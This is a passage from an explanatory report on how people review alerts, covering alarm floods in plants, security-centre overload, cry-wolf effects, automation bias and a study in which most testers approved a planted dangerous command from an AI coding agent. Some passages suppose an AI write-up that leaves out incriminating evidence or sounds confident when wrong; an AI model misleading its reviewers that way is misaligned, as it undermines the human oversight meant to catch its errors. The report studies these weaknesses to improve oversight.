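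The professionals took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. Their response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms. At 30, alarms began to queue, which Strobhar and Harvey attribute to the extra time operators needed to assess new ones.

At 30 alarms in ten minutes, an operator has 20 seconds for each. If the 26-second average is all handling time, the workload was 1.3 and the queue would have grown by about seven alarms every ten minutes. At 15 alarms in ten minutes and 19 seconds each, the workload was just under 0.5. These results fit the formula well, but Chemical Processing does not state whether the averages include the time an alarm waited before the operator turned to it. If they do, some of the rise from 19 to 26 seconds was waiting time, the operators may not have slowed down, and the true workload at 30 alarms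 was below 1.3. The reported queue is evidence of strain either way, but the exact workload is uncertain.

The 19 and 26 seconds also come from different displays, because operators saw the rate of 15 only on the chronological display and the rate of 30 only on the grouped one. This probably makes the slowdown look smaller than it was, since average times were slightly shorter on the grouped display, though the difference was not statistically significant among the professionals. Strobhar and Harvey suggest that grouping may help only when there are many high-priority alarms. The students had more of these at ten alarms in ten minutes than the professionals had at 30.

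The professionals also repeated part of the students' experiment. The two groups performed about equally at ten alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. Experience made a difference only at the higher rate, so a manager who watches a new reviewer on a quiet day may learn little about how that person will cope on a busy one.

### Whether the limits are too strict

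Strobhar and Harvey call the industry limits conservative. They think operators at a plant that meets the limits should be able to manage their alarms, and experienced operators could probably handle more. A journal article with the same title as Uhack's thesis (2015) draws a more cautious conclusion from the students' results. It recommends no more than one alarm a minute, the same as the existing limit for upsets.

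The operators in the second experiment had nothing to do except respond to alarms. Strobhar and Harvey chose this to find the upper limit, and they warn that an alarm rate means little without knowing what other work the operator has. Real operators also monitor the process, adjust it, talk to colleagues and keep records.

An operator who needs 19 seconds per alarm and has no other duties could clear about 31 alarms in ten minutes. At the 49 seconds per alarm that Reising and colleagues estimated from simulator training, the number drops to 12. If other duties also take up a third of the operator's time, it drops to eight, below the limit of ten. The limit therefore looks strict for simple alarms on a simulator but slightly too lenient for an operator who has to diagnose each fault while talking to staff outside.

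The experiments provide even less evidence about the target of one alarm per ten minutes in steady running, because that target applies over whole shifts and months, and no session lasted longer than an hour. People may handle 20 alarms in ten minutes quite well for an hour but badly for a whole shift.

### What overloaded reviewers do

A reviewer who gets more alerts than they have time to resolve has to neglect something. In both Louisiana State experiments, participants kept up their speed on the more important alarms by giving less time to low-priority ones.

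Handling the most important alarms first works well with the mix of priorities in the second experiment. Of 30 alarms in ten minutes, on average 1.5 are high priority, 4.5 are medium and 24 are low. At 26 seconds each, the total workload is 1.3, but the high- and medium-priority alarms account for only 0.26, or about a quarter of the operator's time. The rest is enough for about 17 low-priority alarms, so the seven left over are all low priority.

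Handling alerts in order of priority depends on the priorities being right. Engineers in a plant can work out in advance what happens if a given pump stops, but in a SOC the severity score is often a detector's estimate about an event that an attacker may have tried to disguise. On the day someone mined Bitcoin on the Illinois network, one of the monitor's 24,921 alerts was relevant. An analyst who read only the most severe alerts would have missed it unless the monitor had ranked it among them.

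Ndichu and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of research on alert screening, report that analysts under a constant stream of poor alerts skim by severity and write blanket rules that suppress whole classes of alert. They warn that capable attackers can exploit the blind spots these rules create. Unlike a narrow exception for a known scanner, whose alerts somebody has already explained, a blanket rule also removes alerts that nobody has looked at. This is why the SOC whose customer sold drop tables could not use one.

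MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* describes a study that applied the industrial alarm guidelines to shipping. Fewer than half of the vessels met a benchmark of under 30 alarms an hour. On ships with unattended machinery spaces, alarms disrupted 63% of the crew's rest periods. Overwhelmed crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypassed the alarm circuits, and a bypassed circuit gives no alarm even when a fault is real.

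The evidence for SOCs is weaker than the evidence for control rooms. Ndichu and colleagues base their account of coping habits on interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues, in which analysts described their work from memory. They also note that only a small part of the research they reviewed comes from production or field settings rather than public datasets and simulations. No SOC study among these sources raised the alert rate step by step and timed the response, as the Louisiana State experiments did. Analysts plausibly respond as operators do, since a backlog grows in both settings when alerts arrive faster than people can resolve them, but nobody in this literature has measured the workload at which that response starts.

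An overloaded SOC can fail on either of two fatigue measures proposed by Ndichu and colleagues: undecided alerts and falling accuracy. In the example with 60 alerts an hour, analysts who kept to six minutes per alert would leave ten (17%) undecided. If they cut this to five minutes, they would decide all 60, and a count of undecided alerts would show no problem. Any loss of accuracy would appear only if somebody checked the decisions.

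### How much of the load comes from the human-only rule

In the earlier example, a detector that monitors a million events with a false alarm rate of 0.1% raised 95 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If each alert takes six minutes to review, the true alerts take 9.5 hours and the false ones about 100. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the false alerts take about 400 hours, while the time for true alerts stays the same. The detector's settings create the extra 300 hours of work, and people have to do all of it under the rule that only a person may resolve an alert.

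When only people can resolve alerts, work always moves onto reviewers. Whether they can keep up depends on the workload. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents produces about seven alerts a day. Even at half an hour each, these would take one person only about three and a half hours, so the objection that the rule merely transfers work is weak in this case.

The evidence from process plants supports the stronger claim only indirectly. None of these studies compared people who had to resolve every alarm with people whose software closed some of them. The floods at the 37 consoles are evidence that the alarm systems produced too many alarms, and a plant can reduce the number of alarms without letting software resolve any. Plant operators also have to act on the physical process, while a SOC analyst spends much of the day dismissing alerts that need no action. Automatic closure would therefore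 save more of the analyst's time than the operator's, at the risk of closing a true alert.

The plant evidence establishes that people can handle only so many alarms, that ordinary industrial systems exceed that limit, and that experienced operators respond by giving some alarms less attention. Under a human-only rule, the organisation can't let software resolve the excess, but it can still hire more reviewers or reduce the number of alerts. If it does neither, the alerts stay open, the reviewers speed up, or someone writes a suppression rule.

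Only the first of these is obvious from outside. If reviewers speed up, the record still shows a person's name next to the outcome of every alert. If someone suppresses a class of alerts, the rule technically still holds for the rest, but software now closes the suppressed ones. If reviewers read only the most severe alerts, part of the decision is also automated, because the detector's score determines which alerts nobody reads.

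Ticket systems commonly log when an analyst opens and closes an alert, so a SOC can check for some of this by comparing the time spent on similar alerts on quiet and busy days. If analysts spend six minutes on an alert when ten are waiting and one minute when 500 are waiting, the length of the queue is affecting how closely they look at the evidence.

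## How repeated false alerts change the reviewer's response

After a long run of false alerts, reviewers can handle alerts badly even when they have plenty of time. This is usually called "alert fatigue", but the term covers at least three mechanisms with different remedies. Reviewers may learn to distrust the detector, they may examine a true alert and misjudge it because true alerts are so rare, or their attention may decline over a long shift whatever the alerts contain. A more precise detector should help with distrust and rarity but would do little about declining attention.

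### Learning to distrust the detector

Psychologists call learned distrust the cry-wolf effect, the subject of a 1984 book by Breznitz. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured its effect on people's responses in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so a student whose alarms were 25% true answered roughly a quarter of them. The rest answered all the alarms or none.

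Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who answers a random 25% of them responds correctly 62.5% of the time and catches only a quarter of the real events. Ignoring every alarm would be correct 75% of the time but would catch no real events.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, extended the range to much less reliable alarms. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies, which required mental arithmetic, while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. When the system flagged a container, the student had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass, and could not check whether the alarm was true. Each student worked with a system whose alarms were true 10%, 30%, 50%,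 70% or 90% of the time, and knew the figure from a practice round and a written summary.

By the second block of 100 containers, students whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered only about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time answered nearly all. Individual students varied widely. Of the 35 whose alarms were true at most 50% of the time, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically every one.

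Ignoring the alarms made sense under the rules of this experiment. Students gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one. When only 10% of alarms were true, a student who ignored 100 alarms gained 160 points, while one who answered them all lost 160. Students with less reliable alarms also completed more supply orders. In a security operations centre, a missed attack usually does far more harm than an unnecessary check. If one alert in ten is true, checking is worthwhile whenever a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. The experiment therefore shows that people adjust to unreliable alarms, but we can't use it to predict how many alerts a security analyst would ignore.

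The students also had no access to the evidence behind an alert, which most analysts have. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let participants check an alarm against the underlying data, though checking left less time for their other work. Participants then ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took more effort, but adding another task changed the result. Access to logs may therefore protect analysts from much of the cry-wolf effect, as long as they have time to open them.

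### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

Distrust can affect two kinds of behaviour, which the researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished as compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting on an alert as though it were true, and reliance means taking no action when there is no alert. A security analyst with low compliance dismisses alerts without much thought, while one with low reliance searches the logs even when the detector has flagged nothing.

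Meyer expected false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. A reviewer who judges a detector by experience would then consider both its precision and the share of unflagged events that are harmless. In the earlier example of 1,000 events, precision was only 27%, but 931 of the 933 unflagged events (99.8%) were harmless. Reviewers therefore have good reason to doubt this detector's alerts but to trust it when it doesn't flag an event.

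Manzey and colleagues found roughly this pattern. In one group, only 10% of alarms were true, but 98% of unflagged containers were fine. These students ignored most alarms and almost never intervened without one. At the other extreme, 90% of alarms were true, but only 41% of unflagged containers were fine. These students answered almost every alarm and also sent some unflagged containers for rework. Not every experiment fits the pattern. Manzey and colleagues cite several in which false alarms also made people less likely to trust that all was well when no alarm sounded.

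Low compliance combined with high reliance is dangerous when only a human reviewer can resolve alerts. The reviewer dismisses true alerts because most alerts are false, and has no reason to look for attacks that raised no alert.

### Missing what is rare

People also miss rare targets when there is no detector to distrust. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019) summarises an experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock asked 30 people to find malicious emails. Each person judged 300 emails at their own pace, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the group. Everyone first had to recognise at least 80% of the attacks in a training set.

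Participants who saw the fewest attacks were the least accurate and took the longest over each decision, so their misses do not seem to result from haste. The evidence for this group is thin, though, because 1% of 300 emails is only three attacks per person.

Some of these misses happen even when the reviewer is paying full attention. Suppose an email has a feature that is twice as common in attacks as in harmless mail. If half of all emails are attacks, the feature raises the chance of an attack from 50% to 67%, but if only 1% are attacks, it raises the chance from 1% to about 2%, and a sensible reviewer will probably let the email through. A reviewer who knows that true alerts are rare needs stronger evidence before escalating one, and so will miss more of the attacks that leave only weak evidence.

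The effect of true alerts being rare is hard to separate from the effect of reviewers distrusting alerts, because an experiment that changes the share of false alerts also changes the share of true ones. A reviewer's behaviour gives some clue, since distrust leads people to skip the evidence, while rarity can mislead even someone who reads all of it.

### Declining attention over a long watch

A queue with few alerts can have the opposite problem, as the reviewer waits for hours and then has to act quickly. In *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, Thornburg, Peterse and Liu had 36 people monitor a simulated nuclear reactor for four hours. Each person had to handle one real alarm, after 90, 150 or 210 minutes. There were no false alarms, so nobody could have learned to distrust the system.

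Eleven of the 12 participants with the earliest alarm cleared it, compared with seven of 12 in the middle group and four of 12 in the last. The session ended 30 minutes after the last group's alarm, and participants who cleared an alarm took 51 minutes on average, so that group's result is not a fair measure of attention. The middle group had 90 minutes, so the drop from eleven to seven is more informative, though the difference is only four people.

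Eight of the 18 participants who could use the internet, phones and books cleared the alarm, compared with 14 of the 18 who had no access to them. Even without these distractions, people looked around the room, and across both groups participants spent 44% of their time on unrelated activities. But when Thornburg and colleagues compared individuals, time spent looking at the display before the alarm did not predict who responded well to it. The procedures were also confusing, and the participants were novices. The experiment fits the idea that waiting makes people worse at responding, but it does not establish that wandering attention was the reason.

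### A controlled experiment with intrusion alerts

Most of these experiments used simulated machinery. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested the effect with security alerts. It defines the false alarm rate as the share of alerts that are false, and compares a group with a 50% rate to one with an 86% rate.

The experiment had 52 participants, mostly students, recruited at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, and the analysis covered 51 of them. Each person played a junior analyst and decided whether to escalate each of 50 alerts about "impossible travel", where one account logs in from two distant cities in less time than it takes to travel between them. In one true alert, someone logged in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart, through ordinary home or office connections in both places. In one false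 alert, the account appeared in London and Miami within an hour, but the Miami login came from a phone, and a phone abroad may connect through its home country first. A written guide explained such cases and listed typical travel times. Nobody told the participants how many alerts were false or whether their answers were right.

| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---:|---:|
| True alerts escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
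| True alerts escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were correct, median | 80% | 33% |
| Escalations that were correct, mean | 80% | 42% |
| All alerts judged correctly, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The drop in the share of correct escalations was statistically significant, but the difference in detection was not. Layman and Roden conclude that a less error-prone detector would make analysts considerably more accurate.

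Most of that drop, however, comes from the smaller share of true alerts. On average, participants in the 50% group escalated about 78% of the true alerts and, judging by their precision, roughly 20% of the false ones. At those rates, someone given seven true and 43 false alerts would escalate about five true and eight false, so 39% of their escalations would be correct. The average in the 86% group was 42%. Participants in both groups judged about three-quarters of all alerts correctly. The senior analysts who received the escalations would certainly have had more false ones to deal with, but the figures give little reason to think that the participants' judgement got worse.

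People in the 86% group spent an average of 21.4 seconds on each alert, compared with 15.6 seconds in the other group. This difference is harder to explain by arithmetic, and it is the opposite of the hurried dismissal usually associated with alert fatigue. One participant in the 86% group reported escalating many doubtful alerts to avoid missing a threat.

But some of the difference in time between the two groups may reflect who was in each. Roden reports in his thesis, the first account of this experiment, that he mistakenly put all 20 students from one information security course in the 50% group. Most of the people who had volunteered individually ended up in the other group, and these volunteers took longer, averaging 23.6 minutes compared with 16.7 for all participants. The later article describes the assignment as random and does not mention the mistake.

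### Why the thesis gives 96%

Roden puts the second group's share of false alerts at 96%, with 48 false and two true. The thesis and the article describe the same experiment, since they report the same group sizes and average times, to a hundredth of a minute.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers relabeled five alerts from false to true. The thesis describes a pool of 25 true and 48 false alerts. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020), which presents the alerts as a dataset for other researchers, counts 30 true and 43 false. Both pools contain 73 alerts, and moving five from false to true raises the second group's true alerts from two to seven. However, the scenarios listed in *Cry Wolf* still add up to 25 true and 48 false, and one of its tables gives the second group six true alerts instead of seven. None of the three documents explains the change. The 86% figure is the better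 one to use because it follows the later labels, but the inconsistent counts make it less certain.

The relabelling reverses the result on detection. With the old labels, the group that saw more false alerts caught 98% of the true alerts on average, against 84% in the other group. Roden interpreted this to mean that analysts learn what normal activity looks like from a steady stream of false alerts, so an attack stands out. With the new labels, the group that saw more false alerts averaged 69% and the other group 78%. The first group must have escalated the five relabelled alerts only about 57% of the time, so participants evidently found them hard to classify.

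All three documents still list 25 true and 25 false alerts for the 50% group, but its detection figures also changed, so the relabelling probably affected that group too. The experiment therefore does not show whether false alerts make analysts miss more attacks. It was also short, and a student who sorts 50 alerts in a quarter of an hour has little chance to develop the habits of an analyst who has dismissed false alerts for a year.

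### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a far larger experiment with a more worrying result. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, asks the user for permission before it runs a command. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew that they were in a coding study and being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

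Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline is consistent with alert fatigue, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early, and a long run of harmless requests can't explain most of those approvals. Some testers may not have read the request, some may have read it and missed the danger, and some may not have cared because they were working in an environment built for the study.

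The decline could come from any of the three mechanisms. By the fiftieth request, a tester has learned that the requests are harmless, has seen no dangerous command and has been working for some time. An experiment could separate these effects by planting dangerous commands more often in some sessions, or by varying the number of requests in sessions of equal length. Anthropic does not report such comparisons in its post. It also does not say how many testers the early and late figures are based on, or whether the timing of the dangerous request was random. If it was not random, the people who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked through fastest.

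Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own automated check as the default for many customers, and it reports that the check stopped 89% of the same commands. The catch rate may still be accurate, but an independent repetition would be valuable.

The testers were also not protecting their own code, which developers might read more carefully, though a deadline might make them read less. Claude Code requested permission based on the type of action it was about to take, whereas an alert usually means that a detector has found something suspicious. A message that singles out one command as probably harmful might get more attention than a routine request that follows fifty others. The study is therefore strong evidence about approving everything by hand, which some organisations require, but weaker evidence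 about reviewing what an AI has flagged.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that many do so by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot establish this, because if 99.9% of requests are harmless, a user who examined every one perfectly would approve 99.9% of them.

Suppose 10,000 requests include ten dangerous commands. One user reads them all, stops nine of the ten, and rejects another 291 requests because there is a better way to do the job. A second user reads nothing and rejects 300 at random, which on average stops 0.3 of the dangerous commands. Both users approve 97% of requests. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

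The company adds that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. But developers have many more reasons to object to a plan, including taste and cost, so the gap between 39% and 3% does not measure a difference in attention.

An analyst in a security operations centre who dismisses 99% of alerts may be careless, or 99% of the alerts may be false. A manager can find out which by adding a few known attacks to the queue and counting how many the analyst escalates.

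### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

False alerts may not always make people less responsive. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts warning air traffic controllers at five American facilities that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with a larger share of false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more cases in which aircraft came too close. The researchers concluded that the cry-wolf effect, as this loss of responsiveness is known, seemed to be absent.

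Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. They were watching the traffic themselves, so the alert was a backup. This is consistent with the laboratory finding that people ignore fewer alarms when they can check them. A security analyst cannot watch the network in the same way, and usually starts looking at an event because a detector flagged it.

The controllers' alerts were also fairly reliable by the standards of computer security, with slightly more than half of them true. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded fast when at least 39% of alarms were true and clearly slowed down when only 25% were. The controllers' alerts were above that range on average, while most of the security queues described earlier are far below it. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a modest effect, and they may have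 differed in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts.

Other air traffic systems have much higher rates of false alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* describes a system in West Africa where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. Controllers there had much more reason to stop believing the alerts, so the American results may not apply to them.

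Even a low response rate is hard to interpret in air traffic control. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. A controller who has already turned an aircraft, or who sees a warning vanish almost at once, may have no reason to respond. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at en-route facilities were a nuisance. They based this partly on how often and when controllers responded, so the estimate is not independent evidence that nuisance alerts caused the lack of response.

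### Whether fatigue explains the Target breach

Writers on alert fatigue often cite the 2013 breach at Target, where staff in Minneapolis did nothing about a correct alert that the team in Bangalore had passed to them. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the published outline of events fits several others.

Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis staff distrusted the detector. If so, it may have been because the detector was new, not because it had misled them. The staff may instead have looked at the alert and judged it harmless, had too many others waiting, or assumed that Bangalore was dealing with it. Fatigue does not explain what happened in Bangalore, where the team saw the alert first and took it seriously enough to escalate it.

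To decide between these explanations, it would help to know how many of the detector's earlier alerts had been false, how many others were waiting in Minneapolis that day, and whether anyone there opened this one. Without these facts, the Target case clearly shows that a human decision failed to stop an attack the software had detected, but it does not show why.

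## How the AI's verdict influences the reviewer

Reviewers learn to distrust a detector that is often wrong, but they may accept the mistakes of one that is usually right. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. A reviewer commits an error of commission by following a wrong verdict, for example by closing a true alert that the AI labelled benign or isolating a healthy server that it labelled infected. A reviewer commits an error of omission by missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

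A related term, complacency, means checking the AI's work less than the risk warrants, whether or not errors result. Complacency does no harm while the AI is right, so a manager who only counts errors may not notice it until the AI makes a serious mistake.

### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka describes the experiment in more detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

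Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

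The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though the correct information was on the screen. Of the 39 students in this analysis, only one followed none of the wrong instructions, and nine followed all six.

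Skitka also reports 65% accuracy for the aided students on the unannounced events, but their average of 2.44 misses implies 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gives error rates of 41% and 65%, which match the averages.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still followed its wrong instructions, so asking reviewers how much they trust an AI may reveal little about how they use it.

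The NASA report shows that students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events than students without it, 88.7 against 83.7 on average. The journal abstract states that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the 12 events the aid got wrong. On those events, students with the aid gave about six fewer correct responses, while on the other 88 they gave about 11 more (83.0 against 71.9). The aid therefore helped overall if every event counts the same, but in a security operations centre one missed intrusion can outweigh many correct dismissals.

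### Why experience does not prevent it

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would help confirm a fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

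In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that they tended to remember seeing supporting signs that had not been there. An analyst who explains a decision afterwards may make the same mistake, so a written justification is weak proof that the analyst checked the evidence it lists.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one that a machine seems to handle well. If nothing goes wrong, checking less seems safe, and the person may then check even less. Experience with a reliable system can therefore encourage the habit. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, whether they work alone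 or in teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

### How a verdict changes the evidence a reviewer demands

Signal detection theory distinguishes a reviewer's ability to tell true alerts from false ones from the criterion, which is how much evidence the reviewer needs before escalating. The AI's verdict can change the criterion even when the reviewer's ability stays the same.

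Suppose a reviewer reads the logs behind each alert and forms an impression of how suspicious it is. These impressions average 0 for false alerts and 2 for true alerts, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer escalates any alert above a certain level of suspicion, called the criterion. Because the two curves overlap, the reviewer will make some mistakes with any criterion. Without a verdict from the AI, the criterion is 1. The reviewer lowers it to 0 if the AI labels an alert malicious, because less evidence is then needed, and raises it to 2 if the AI labels the alert benign.

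| AI's verdict | Criterion | True alerts escalated | False alerts escalated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Malicious | 0 | 98% | 50% |
| Benign | 2 | 50% | 2% |

When the AI wrongly labels a true alert benign, this reviewer's chance of catching it falls from 84% to 50%, even though the reviewer has read the same logs with the same skill.

Being influenced by the verdict does not make the reviewer irrational. Suppose that half of 1,000 alerts are true, and that the AI judges 88% of both the true and the false alerts correctly. It then labels 440 of the 500 true alerts malicious and wrongly labels the other 60 benign. Without verdicts, the reviewer would miss about 70 of the 440 and ten of the 60. With verdicts, the reviewer misses ten of the 440 and 30 of the 60, so total misses fall from about 80 to 40. Needless escalations fall by the same amount.

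An error of commission is therefore not enough to prove that a reviewer relies on the AI too much. It depends on whether the change in criterion is larger than the AI's accuracy justifies. In this example, the criterion that minimises the total cost of errors is:

criterion = 1 + ½ × ln(odds that the alert is false × cost of a needless escalation ÷ cost of a miss)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When an AI that is right 88% of the time labels an alert benign, the odds are about 7.3 to 1 that the alert is false. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the formula then gives a criterion of about 2. If the AI were less accurate, the best criterion would be closer to 1. An attacker could exploit a reviewer who keeps using 2 by finding a kind of attack that the AI usually labels benign, because the AI's accuracy on that attack would be well below its 88% average.

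The same formula explains how one person can dismiss true alerts from one detector and accept false ones from another. Suppose both errors are equally bad. If only one in ten alerts from a noisy detector is true, the best criterion is 2.1, and the reviewer misses 54% of the true alerts. If nine in ten alerts from an accurate detector are true, the best criterion is −0.1, and the reviewer escalates 54% of the false alerts. The reviewer may look cynical in the first case and gullible in the second, although their skill and reasoning are the same in both. If the reviewer also learns to distrust the noisy detector and stops opening the logs, they can miss even more true alerts.

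If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless escalation, the best criterion for the noisy detector drops from 2.1 to 0.95. The reviewer then catches 85% of the true alerts and escalates 17% of the false ones. A SOC that rewards analysts for closing tickets pushes them toward a higher criterion, because needless escalations then hurt the analyst more and misses may not hurt the analyst at all.

### When the AI also chooses the evidence

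The example assumes that the reviewer forms an impression from the logs themselves. This is plausible if the AI adds only a score or a one-word verdict. An explanation has more influence because it focuses the reviewer on some of the evidence. If an LLM writes up a whole investigation, the reviewer may never open the logs, and then has to judge whether the AI's account is convincing instead of whether the event was harmful.

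If the AI labels true alerts benign and the reviewer uses a criterion of 2, the verdict alone reduces the reviewer's catch rate from 84% to 50%. Suppose the AI's write-up also leaves out an incriminating login, and that such omissions reduce the average suspicion of the affected true alerts from 2 to 1. The reviewer then catches only 16% of them. Telling the reviewer to be more sceptical would not fully make up for the omissions, because the reviewer has lost evidence that distinguishes true alerts from false ones.

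A summary can also hide disagreement. A reviewer who received only the final conclusion about the seven successful logins would not know that one of the LLM agents had claimed to see signs of compromise. To find out what a summary leaves out, the reviewer has to check the original logs, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

### What studies of security alerts have found

Researchers have studied automation bias much less in SOCs than in cockpits. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a review of 48 articles by Tilbury and Flowerday, recommends that each tool show analysts its past accuracy, its confidence in each recommendation, the alternatives, and the options it rejected. The review draws these design requirements from the literature and does not test whether they make analysts more accurate.

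Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed people sorting simulated alerts with help from an AI tool. The alerts included clear attacks, harmless events, doubtful cases and some on which the tool gave misleading advice. One group gradually accepted more of the tool's recommendations and took less time over each. Another group became sceptical after the tool made an early mistake, and continued to check and override it even when it was right.

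Malamas and Koutras conclude that early experience tends to settle how much people rely on a tool. But all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so differences in early experience cannot fully explain why some came to accept the tool's advice and others resisted it. The methods and results sections also give no sample size or statistical test, and not all participants were professional analysts.

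Participants were also more likely to accept a recommendation in definite language than one in cautious language, and some cited the tool's tone as a reason for accepting it. If an LLM writes just as confidently when it is wrong, its tone changes the reviewer's threshold for accepting a recommendation without helping the reviewer judge whether it is correct.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, report much larger effects, but their study had no human participants. They used a public dataset of network traffic and assumed that analysts escalate an alert when a model's estimated probability of an attack reaches a fixed threshold. They set this threshold at 70% for analysts who see raw confidence scores. Their proposed display showed calibrated scores, adjusted so that, for example, about 30% of the alerts scored at 30% are attacks. It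 also recommended escalation at 9.1%, because they treated a miss as ten times as bad as a false escalation, which gives a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 10).

| Assumed rule, simpler of two models | Missed attacks | False escalations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Escalate at 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Escalate at 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Escalate at 9.1%, with calibrated scores | 2,286 | 20,396 |

A much lower threshold catches more attacks and produces more false escalations. The simulation shows how much changing the threshold can matter, but not whether a display would lead real analysts to change theirs. With the second, more complex model, raising the threshold to 70% added only 109 misses and removed more than 4,000 false escalations, so the total cost fell slightly.

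The proposed display also marked uncertain alerts, and a safety rule escalated any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%. This rule could not have affected the results, because every such alert was already above the 9.1% threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed an experiment with 40 participants, which would be a far better test.

Analysts may not want to share decisions with an AI. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 SOC analysts and found that they preferred tasks to be either done entirely by people or fully automated, with little interest in anything in between. An AI that recommends a disposition for a person to approve falls in between. The survey measured preferences, so it does not show which arrangement catches more attacks.

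### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Good advice can help people respond to alarms, at least when the alarms are few. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided them into four groups of 23, each with more support than the last:

| Group | Non-critical alarms filtered out | Procedures | AI advice |
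|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

The AI detected faults early, warned of their possible consequences and listed corrective steps. Its instructions were shorter than the normal procedures and were adapted to the plant's current condition. Every participant dealt with a failed pressure control, a failed nitrogen supply and a reactor at risk of overheating. Only the reactor fault caused an alarm flood.

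Amazu and colleagues analysed data from 87 participants. In the two faults without an alarm flood, the group with AI advice reacted sooner and restored the pressure faster than the group that had everything except the AI. The AI group also had fewer alarms to deal with, probably because they corrected the fault before it spread. In the alarm flood, the only statistically significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms, which takes one press of a button and does not correct anything.

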